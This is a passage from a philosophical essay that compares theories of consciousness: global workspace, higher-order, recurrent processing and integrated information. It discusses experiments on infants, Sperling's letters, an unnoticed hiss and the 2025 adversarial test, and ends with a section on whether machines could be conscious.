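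Dretske can reply that your visual states still have the functions they evolved to have on Earth, so you still wrongly represent the sky as blue. Tye can say something similar, because your eyes don't work as they evolved to while you wear the lenses. It is odd that someone could be wrong about the colour of almost everything for fifty years and get along perfectly well, but calling this a mistake isn't absurd, because the lenses do reverse the colours.

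That reply doesn't work for a creature without an evolutionary history. Suppose lightning makes one Swampman on Earth and another on Inverted Earth, the second with colour-reversing lenses in his eyes. Their brains are exactly alike when they look at the sky. On Tye's account each represents the colour he tracks, so one experiences blue and the other yellow. Anyone who thinks experience depends only on the brain will reject this.

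Block later offered a real case, a 2004 experiment by Marisa Carrasco and colleagues. The researchers showed participants two striped patches, one on each side of the point they were looking at, and briefly flashed a dot to draw their attention to one side. The attended patch seemed to have more contrast between its light and dark stripes. An attended patch with 22% contrast looked about the same as an unattended one with 28%.

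An unchanged patch can look different depending on where you attend. Block argues that neither look is an illusion, because there is no single correct way to spread your attention. He concludes that if both experiences represent the patch's contrast accurately, they must represent the same contrast.

The last step doesn't follow if experiences represent contrast only roughly. Suppose you represent the patch as having between 18% and 26% contrast when you ignore it, and between 21% and 31% when you attend to it. Both contents are accurate, since the real figure is 22%. But they differ, and the representationalist can say that this is why the patch looks different. Block objects that we can see smaller differences in contrast than such wide ranges would suggest. But someone who can compare two patches precisely may still represent each of them roughly, as Block himself suggested about people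 with absolute pitch.

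## Whether experience requires access, higher-order awareness or feedback in the brain

Tye and Dretske both require an experience to supply information to a system that forms beliefs or learns, but they say little about how a brain does this. Four theories from neuroscience and philosophy are more specific. They all imply that sorting stimuli correctly isn't enough for experience, but they differ on what else is required.

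Global workspace and higher-order theories tie experience to thought or something close to it, and usually give an important role to the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead. Recurrent processing theory and integrated information theory locate experience mainly towards the back of the brain, where the visual areas are.

### Broadcasting to many systems

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed the global workspace theory, and the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene developed it into a theory of the brain. It holds that many specialised systems process information at once without our being aware of it. Sensory signals compete, and the winner suddenly sets off lasting activity across a network that links distant parts of the brain, which Dehaene calls "ignition". The network makes the information available for reasoning, memory, planning and speech, and the theory identifies experience with this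 broadcasting. On this theory, people don't experience the hidden numbers that speed up their answers, because the network hasn't broadcast them.

Block's idea of access has moved in the same direction. In 1995 he required only that a content be poised for use, but he later found this unsatisfactory, because a toothache is something that happens and being poised is only a readiness. He now prefers to say that the brain must actually broadcast the content, or encode it in the systems used for thought. He adds that a content isn't poised if you would have to shift your attention to use it. This answers the worry that you had access to the pneumatic drill before noon, since you weren't yet attending to it. But this higher standard for access also makes experience without access easier to find.

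Block objects that if the workspace encodes colours using concepts, Dehaene's theory can't explain why we see more shades than we have concepts for. A workspace theorist can reply that broadcasting doesn't require concepts. Carruthers, for example, thinks the brain can broadcast the fine detail of a perception along with any concepts that apply to it.

### Representing one's own state

According to higher-order theories, a state is conscious only if the subject represents herself as being in it. In David Rosenthal's version, a woman consciously sees red when she has a thought that she is seeing red. The thought must not seem to her to come from inference, which excludes a blindsight patient who works out from his test scores that he must be perceiving something. She need not be aware of the thought, but it is conceptual, so she needs some concept of what she is seeing.

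Other higher-order theories don't require a concept of red to experience red. Hakwan Lau and Axel Cleeremans think the higher-order state tracks how reliable a perception is as a guide to the world. Lau sometimes compares this state to a pointer, which could explain why you don't experience a faint elephant whenever the cells that respond to elephants fire at random.

Block objects to Rosenthal's version. Suppose I have a thought that I am seeing green, which lasts two seconds, and during this time I have two perceptions of green, only one of which is conscious. The thought fits both equally well, so it can't explain why only one is conscious. Rosenthal could reply that the conscious perception is the one that caused the thought. But a perception of crimson might cause a thought that I am smelling vomit. The theory would then count the perception of crimson as conscious, even though it would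 seem to me that I was smelling vomit.

Rosenthal accepts that someone can have a higher-order thought that she has a perception without having that perception, and that what it is like for her will then be the same as if she had it. He says we are conscious of ourselves as being in conscious states "whether or not we are actually in them". On this view, what an experience is like depends on the higher-order thought alone. An infant whose visual system represents blue would experience blue only if she also had a suitable higher-order thought.

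### Feedback within sensory areas

According to the neuroscientist Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory, experience requires feedback between visual areas of the brain, but not thought or broadcasting. When you look at a picture, signals pass from the primary visual cortex to later visual areas in roughly a tenth of a second. Lamme thinks this first sweep can be enough to categorise the picture as a face or an animal, but that you experience nothing until the later areas send signals back to the earlier ones. Once the signals also reach frontal and parietal areas, you can report what you see. If they don't reach those areas, Lamme thinks you may have an experience that you firmly deny having.

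In 2001, Alvaro Pascual-Leone and Vincent Walsh found some evidence that feedback is important. They made people see moving flashes by applying a magnetic pulse over a brain area that responds to motion. A second pulse over the primary visual cortex, 5 to 45 milliseconds later, tended to stop people from seeing the flashes move. Since the first pulse had started the activity in the motion area, the second seems to have interfered with signals coming back to the primary visual cortex. This suggests that experiencing motion requires feedback. It doesn't show that feedback is enough, because the second pulse may also have kept the information out of the workspace.

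### Integrated information

Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory identifies experience with the power of a system to affect itself as a whole. Φ (phi) measures this power. Roughly, you divide the system into two parts, cut the connections from one part to the other, and work out how much this changes the system's effects on itself. Φ is the change for the cut that makes the least difference.

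In a purely feedforward network, signals only ever run from earlier layers to later ones. Such a network scores zero, for the following reason:

1. Put the last layer in one part and all the other layers in the other.
2. Cut the connections that run from the last layer back to the rest.
3. There are no such connections, so the cut changes nothing.
4. The smallest possible change is therefore zero, and so is Φ.

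How well the network sorts its inputs makes no difference to whether it has experience. Tononi accepts, however, that a tiny device with the right internal loop would have a minimal experience.

In 2019 Adrien Doerig and colleagues raised a difficulty for both Lamme and Tononi. If a network with feedback runs for a limited number of steps, someone could in principle build a feedforward network with a separate copy of its units for each step. The new network would be much larger but would give the same output for every input. Tononi has to say that the original may have experience and the feedforward one has none. If he is right, behaviour alone can't provide evidence for his theory.

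### Block's argument from infants

Block uses the infants who sort colours without colour concepts to argue against both workspace and higher-order theories:

1. Infants between about 6 and 11 months old experience colours.
2. They do not normally use colour concepts, notice colours or reason from them.
3. If experiencing a colour required broadcasting it to the systems used for thought, or thinking about one's own perception of it, these infants would not experience colours.
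4. So experiencing a colour requires neither of these.

Kaldy and Blaser found that nine-month-olds looked longer when an object changed colour, which is a reason to doubt premise 2. Premise 1 is also open to doubt, and Block concedes that there is no direct evidence for it. His indirect evidence is that infants seem to get bored with a colour they keep seeing, and he has never heard of anyone getting bored in this way with something they perceived unconsciously.

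Sea slugs also respond less and less to repeated touches, but Block can reply that the slug's reflex merely weakens, whereas the infant prefers to look at something else, such as her feet. This reply makes premise 2 harder to defend. If the infant chooses where to look because one colour bores her and another doesn't, information about colour has reached the systems that control attention and voluntary movement. Block can say that this isn't *rational* control, but a workspace theorist may well think that information with these effects has been broadcast.

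There is some evidence that infants have a workspace. In 2013 Sid Kouider and colleagues briefly showed faces to infants aged 5, 12 and 15 months while recording electrical activity from the scalp. When a face stayed on the screen long enough, they found a late response similar to the one Dehaene associates with ignition in adults. This response was weaker and slower in the youngest infants. The experiment used only faces, and infants may not broadcast colours in the same way.

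Block considers the objection that infants' colour perceptions are available for reasoning because infants could reason from them after some training. He answers that a creature doesn't have an ability just because someone could give it that ability. This is true in general, but Wilcox's infants needed so little training that the information must have been close to available already.

Rosenthal can reply that the infants see colours unconsciously. He can also reject premise 2, because he thinks that higher-order thoughts can be very simple and that creatures without language may have them. An infant might think, in effect, only that she is seeing something different. But his theory then implies that she experiences only a difference when she looks at a bright blue toy, which is hard to believe.

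The pointer version is easier to defend, because it doesn't require the infant to have a concept of blue. Block replies that infants who don't notice colours probably have no pointers to their perceptions of them. But a mechanism that only separates reliable signals from noise might work long before the infant notices anything. Lamme and Tononi can accept Block's whole argument.

### Carruthers on animals

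Carruthers used to hold a higher-order theory on which an experience must be available to a system that can think about it. This theory seemed to rule out experience in most animals. He later adopted the global workspace theory, and in *Human and Animal Minds* (2019) he argued that there may be no fact of the matter about whether animals have experiences.

Carruthers thinks we form the concept of experience from our own case, and that our experiences have in common that a human mind broadcasts them. Other animals have something like our workspace, but it may feed into fewer systems or different ones. Our concept doesn't settle how similar to a human mind another mind has to be, and he thinks the animal has no further property to discover. Asking whether it has experience would be a bit like asking whether a stool with a very low back is a chair.

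Carruthers's argument is about animals, but someone could say the same about young infants. Premise 1 would then be neither true nor false, and Block couldn't rely on it. Most people will object that a crying baby is either in pain or not. Carruthers would say that this seems obvious only because we imagine her pain by thinking of our own. His answer assumes that experience is nothing more than broadcasting, which Block denies.

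### Sperling's letters

Adults can report only experiences they have access to, so their reports can't show whether experience occurs without access. In *The Methodological Puzzle of Phenomenal Consciousness*, Phillips examines several attempts to get around this problem.

The best-known evidence comes from George Sperling's experiments of 1960. He flashed letters for 50 milliseconds, for example 12 letters in three rows of four. People could name only about four of them, though they often said they had seen more. When Sperling played a high, medium or low tone just after the letters disappeared to tell people which row to report, they could name about three of the four letters in that row. Since they couldn't know the row in advance, they must have kept information about roughly nine of the 12 letters. The tone no longer helped when it came a second after the letters disappeared.

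Block's explanation is that people experienced all or nearly all of the letters but could get only about four into working memory. In 2003, Lamme and his colleagues found a longer-lasting effect with eight rectangles, each upright or on its side. When a cue shown before the second display pointed to the rectangle that might have changed, people could say whether it had changed as if they had remembered six or seven of the rectangles. Without the cue, they performed as if they had remembered about four.

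Carruthers objects that these results may show only a difference between rich perception and limited memory, and that people may have access to both. Block replies that people have to attend to a letter before they can reason about it, so they don't have access, in his sense, to all 12 letters. This part of their disagreement is about what "access" means.

A second objection is that people may not have experienced each letter in detail. In 2009 Vincent de Gardelle and colleagues put some shapes that only resembled letters into displays like Sperling's, and people tended to take them for real letters. Perhaps they experienced a block of letter-like shapes, and experienced a particular letter only when the tone drew their attention to it. Claire Sergent and colleagues (2013) found that a cue can work in this way. People were more likely to see a faint pattern if a cue drew their attention to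 its location up to 0.4 seconds after it disappeared.

If Sperling's tone had the same effect, then the brain held information about nine letters, but the person didn't experience nine specific letters before the tone. Sperling's results fit this explanation and Block's equally well.

### A noise noticed only when it stops

Block's drill example is like noticing a refrigerator's hum only when it stops. Amir, Assaf and colleagues (2023), in *Experiencing without knowing*, recreated this situation in the laboratory. Each trial began with a mixture of sounds, such as a dog barking, bells and a pure tone. Two-thirds of the 48 trials also included a quiet hiss. The other sounds stopped one by one while people answered questions about what they could hear. When only the hiss remained, they said whether they heard anything. The hiss then stopped, and they said whether they had noticed a change.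 Finally, they heard two different hisses and chose the one that had been playing.

In some trials, people said they heard nothing but then noticed when the hiss stopped. This happened in about 12% of the trials with a hiss, and Amir and colleagues had to test 103 people to find 40 who did it at least four times. The results for choosing the right hiss, converted here from the odds they report, were roughly as follows:

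| What the person said | Chose the right hiss |
|---|---|
| Heard the hiss and noticed it stop | 82% |
| Heard nothing but noticed it stop | 71% |
| Heard nothing and noticed no change | 54%, not reliably above chance |

Amir and colleagues conclude that in the second kind of trial people had experienced the hiss without access to it at the time. They argue that unconscious processing can't explain the 71%, because it should have helped just as much in the third kind of trial, where the sounds were the same.

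This doesn't follow if the strength of the brain's internal signal varies from trial to trial, as signal detection theory assumes. A stronger signal would make people more likely both to notice the hiss stopping and to choose the right hiss. We would then expect a difference between the two kinds of trial even if people experienced the hiss in neither. The difference was also only just statistically significant, in a comparison of only 20 people.

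People might also have learned about the hiss from the moment it stopped. To test this, Amir and colleagues played another 40 people a tone followed by 30, 40 or 50 milliseconds of hiss. Even when people said they had heard the hiss, they chose correctly only about 53% to 58% of the time, so the ending alone probably doesn't explain the 71%. But the hiss in the main experiment lasted much longer, which gave unconscious processing more time to build up information about it.

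People may also have heard the hiss but not thought it worth calling "something". In the first four trials with a hiss, they more often denied hearing it and then noticed it stop than reported it from the start. After that, they usually reported it, perhaps because they had learned what counted as a sound in this experiment. The researchers asked them directly and repeatedly, so in later trials they were less likely to leave out a hiss they had heard, though they still may have done so.

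Liad Mudrik, this study's senior author, has since described such cases differently. In *On a confusion about there being two types of consciousness*, Mudrik, Faivre and colleagues (2025) argue that a state is conscious only if it has the right sort of content to be experienced and is also accessed. On this view, the hiss was unconscious while it played and became conscious afterwards, when people accessed it. Mudrik and colleagues think that sensory theories explain what experiences are like and cognitive theories explain access, so the two could complement each other.

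Phillips (*In defense of a distinction*, 2026) objects that defining consciousness to include access can't refute Block's claim that there can be something it is like to be in a state without access to it. Phillips is right, because the dispute over the hiss is about whether people experienced it before it stopped, and a new definition doesn't answer that.

### Experience that people do not think about

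In binocular rivalry, a person looks at a different picture with each eye and usually sees one for a few seconds and then the other. The pictures stay the same while the experience changes, so researchers can look for brain activity that changes with the experience. Activity in the prefrontal cortex changes with it, but that may be because people are pressing buttons to report what they see.

Researchers can infer what someone sees from involuntary eye movements instead of having them press a button. Vishal Kapoor and colleagues (2022) used this method with monkeys and could tell from prefrontal activity which of two patterns a monkey was seeing. Many took this to support theories that connect experience with thought. Block replies that the monkey may well be thinking about the patterns, because it sits through thousands of trials with nothing else to do. He calls this the bored monkey problem.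 Sergent and colleagues (2021) occasionally asked people during an experiment what was on their minds, and found that prefrontal activity was closely connected with thinking about the stimulus.

Block proposes a "no-cognition" method, in which people's experience changes but they neither report the change nor think about it. His main example is a 2015 experiment by Jan Brascamp and colleagues, who showed each eye a different set of randomly moving dots. Perception switched between the eyes, but the two sets looked so similar that people couldn't tell when it switched. The frontal and parietal activity that usually accompanies a switch almost disappeared. Block concludes that this activity comes from thinking about the change rather than from experiencing it.

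The experiment is good evidence that perception can switch with little involvement from the frontal areas. It is weaker evidence for experience without access. Participants could have said at any moment that they saw moving dots, so they had access to most of what they experienced. And a switch that nobody can notice may change which eye's signals the brain uses without changing what the person experiences. Amir and colleagues also point out that Block's method separates experience from attention, not from access.

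### The adversarial test of 2025

Supporters of rival theories of consciousness have usually tested their own theories with their own methods. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) tested two theories whose supporters had agreed in advance which results would count against each. Neutral teams recorded brain activity in 256 people and analysed the data. They used three recording methods, including electrodes inside the skulls of epilepsy patients.

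People looked for particular targets among faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes. Each picture faced left, right or forwards and stayed on the screen for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. The main predictions and results were these:

| Question | Global workspace | Integrated information | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is there information about what people see? | The prefrontal cortex must have it | The back of the brain has the most | Both areas distinguished faces from objects, but the prefrontal cortex had little or no information about which way a face pointed |
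| What happens while a picture stays on the screen? | Prefrontal ignition when it appears and again when it disappears | Activity at the back lasts as long as the picture | Some activity at the back lasted, but the predicted second ignition didn't occur |
| Which areas work together? | The prefrontal cortex and areas selective for faces or objects, briefly | Early and later visual areas, for as long as the experience lasts | The agreed measure supported neither; another measure found brief links of both kinds |

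The missing second ignition is a serious problem for the workspace theory. When a face disappears and leaves a blank screen, your experience changes, so the workspace should update. Ferrante and colleagues found responses to the disappearance elsewhere in the brain, which makes it unlikely that their methods missed a response in the prefrontal cortex. People could also see which way the faces pointed, so the workspace should have broadcast that too.

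The most direct problem for integrated information theory is that early and later visual areas didn't stay synchronised. This evidence is weaker, because only 12 electrodes were in the earliest visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. The theory also predicted lasting activity at the back of the brain, but this activity appeared at only 25 of the 657 electrodes there.

Ferrante and colleagues give no overall verdict. They tested where each theory locates experience in the brain, and a theory's supporters could change the location but keep its central idea. For example, they could propose that information about orientation reaches a workspace outside the prefrontal cortex. The results also challenge higher-order theories in which the prefrontal cortex supplies the content of experience, but not pointer versions, which leave the content in the visual areas.

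People saw every picture clearly, so the experiment didn't compare seeing with not seeing. Lasting activity at the back of the brain might reflect visual processing that would go on without experience. The design therefore couldn't test whether someone can experience a thing without access to it. A later review, *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, argues that the main lesson is about the limits of such measurements, and notes that workspace theorists have published their own interpretation of the data.

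Further tests may help. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes how to test the same two theories in monkeys and mice, where researchers can record from single neurons much more widely than in humans. *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* concerns the part of each eye that has no receptors. Integrated information theory predicts that the unusual connections there distort how space looks, even without any neural activity.

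### Machines

The four theories also have different implications for machines. In 2017 Dehaene, Lau and Kouider argued that most artificial systems of the time carried out only the kinds of computation that our brains perform unconsciously. They suggested that anyone who wants to build a conscious machine should copy the computations behind human consciousness, which they took to be broadcasting and self-monitoring.

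Block doubts that copying the computations would be enough. In 1978 he imagined the people of China using radios to do the work of individual neurons, so that together they controlled an artificial body as a brain would. The system might be organised like a person's mind, but it is hard to believe that it would feel pain. In 1995 he described a robot that does the same computations as a person but has no experience because its brain is made of silicon, though he claimed only that such a robot is conceivable.

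In "Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?" (2025), Block argues that experience may depend on the biological mechanisms that carry out the brain's computations. If so, a simple animal is a better candidate for experience than a sophisticated machine, but the machine is the better candidate if the computations matter instead. Block doesn't claim to know which is right. He also says in his 2023 book that he is less certain about robot perception than about the perception of actual creatures.

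Mudrik and colleagues agree with Block that an artificial system could have access to its own states without experience. Tononi goes further and says an ordinary digital computer would have almost no experience even if it simulated a whole human brain, because Φ depends on how the physical parts affect one another and not on the program.

### Verdicts on four cases

In the table below, "stated" means that a leading supporter of the theory has given the verdict, either for this case or for cases of its kind. "Inferred" means that the verdict seems to follow from the theory. The blindsight verdicts assume that the patient really sees nothing, which Phillips disputes. The verdicts on the amnesic concern whether he experiences the dots while he sorts them, not whether he remembers earlier patterns.

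| Theory | Feedforward image classifier | Blindsight response | Infant seeing blue | Amnesic sorting dot patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global workspace | No (stated) | No (stated) | Yes, if her brain broadcasts the colour (inferred) | Yes (inferred) |
| Higher-order, Rosenthal's version | No (inferred) | No (stated) | Only if she has a suitable thought about seeing it (inferred) | Yes (inferred) |
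| Higher-order, pointer version | No (inferred) | No (stated) | Yes, if a pointer picks out her perception (inferred) | Yes (inferred) |
| Recurrent processing | No (inferred) | No (stated) | Yes, if there is enough feedback in her visual areas (inferred) | Yes (inferred) |
| Integrated information | No (stated) | Probably not (inferred) | Probably (inferred) | Yes (inferred) |
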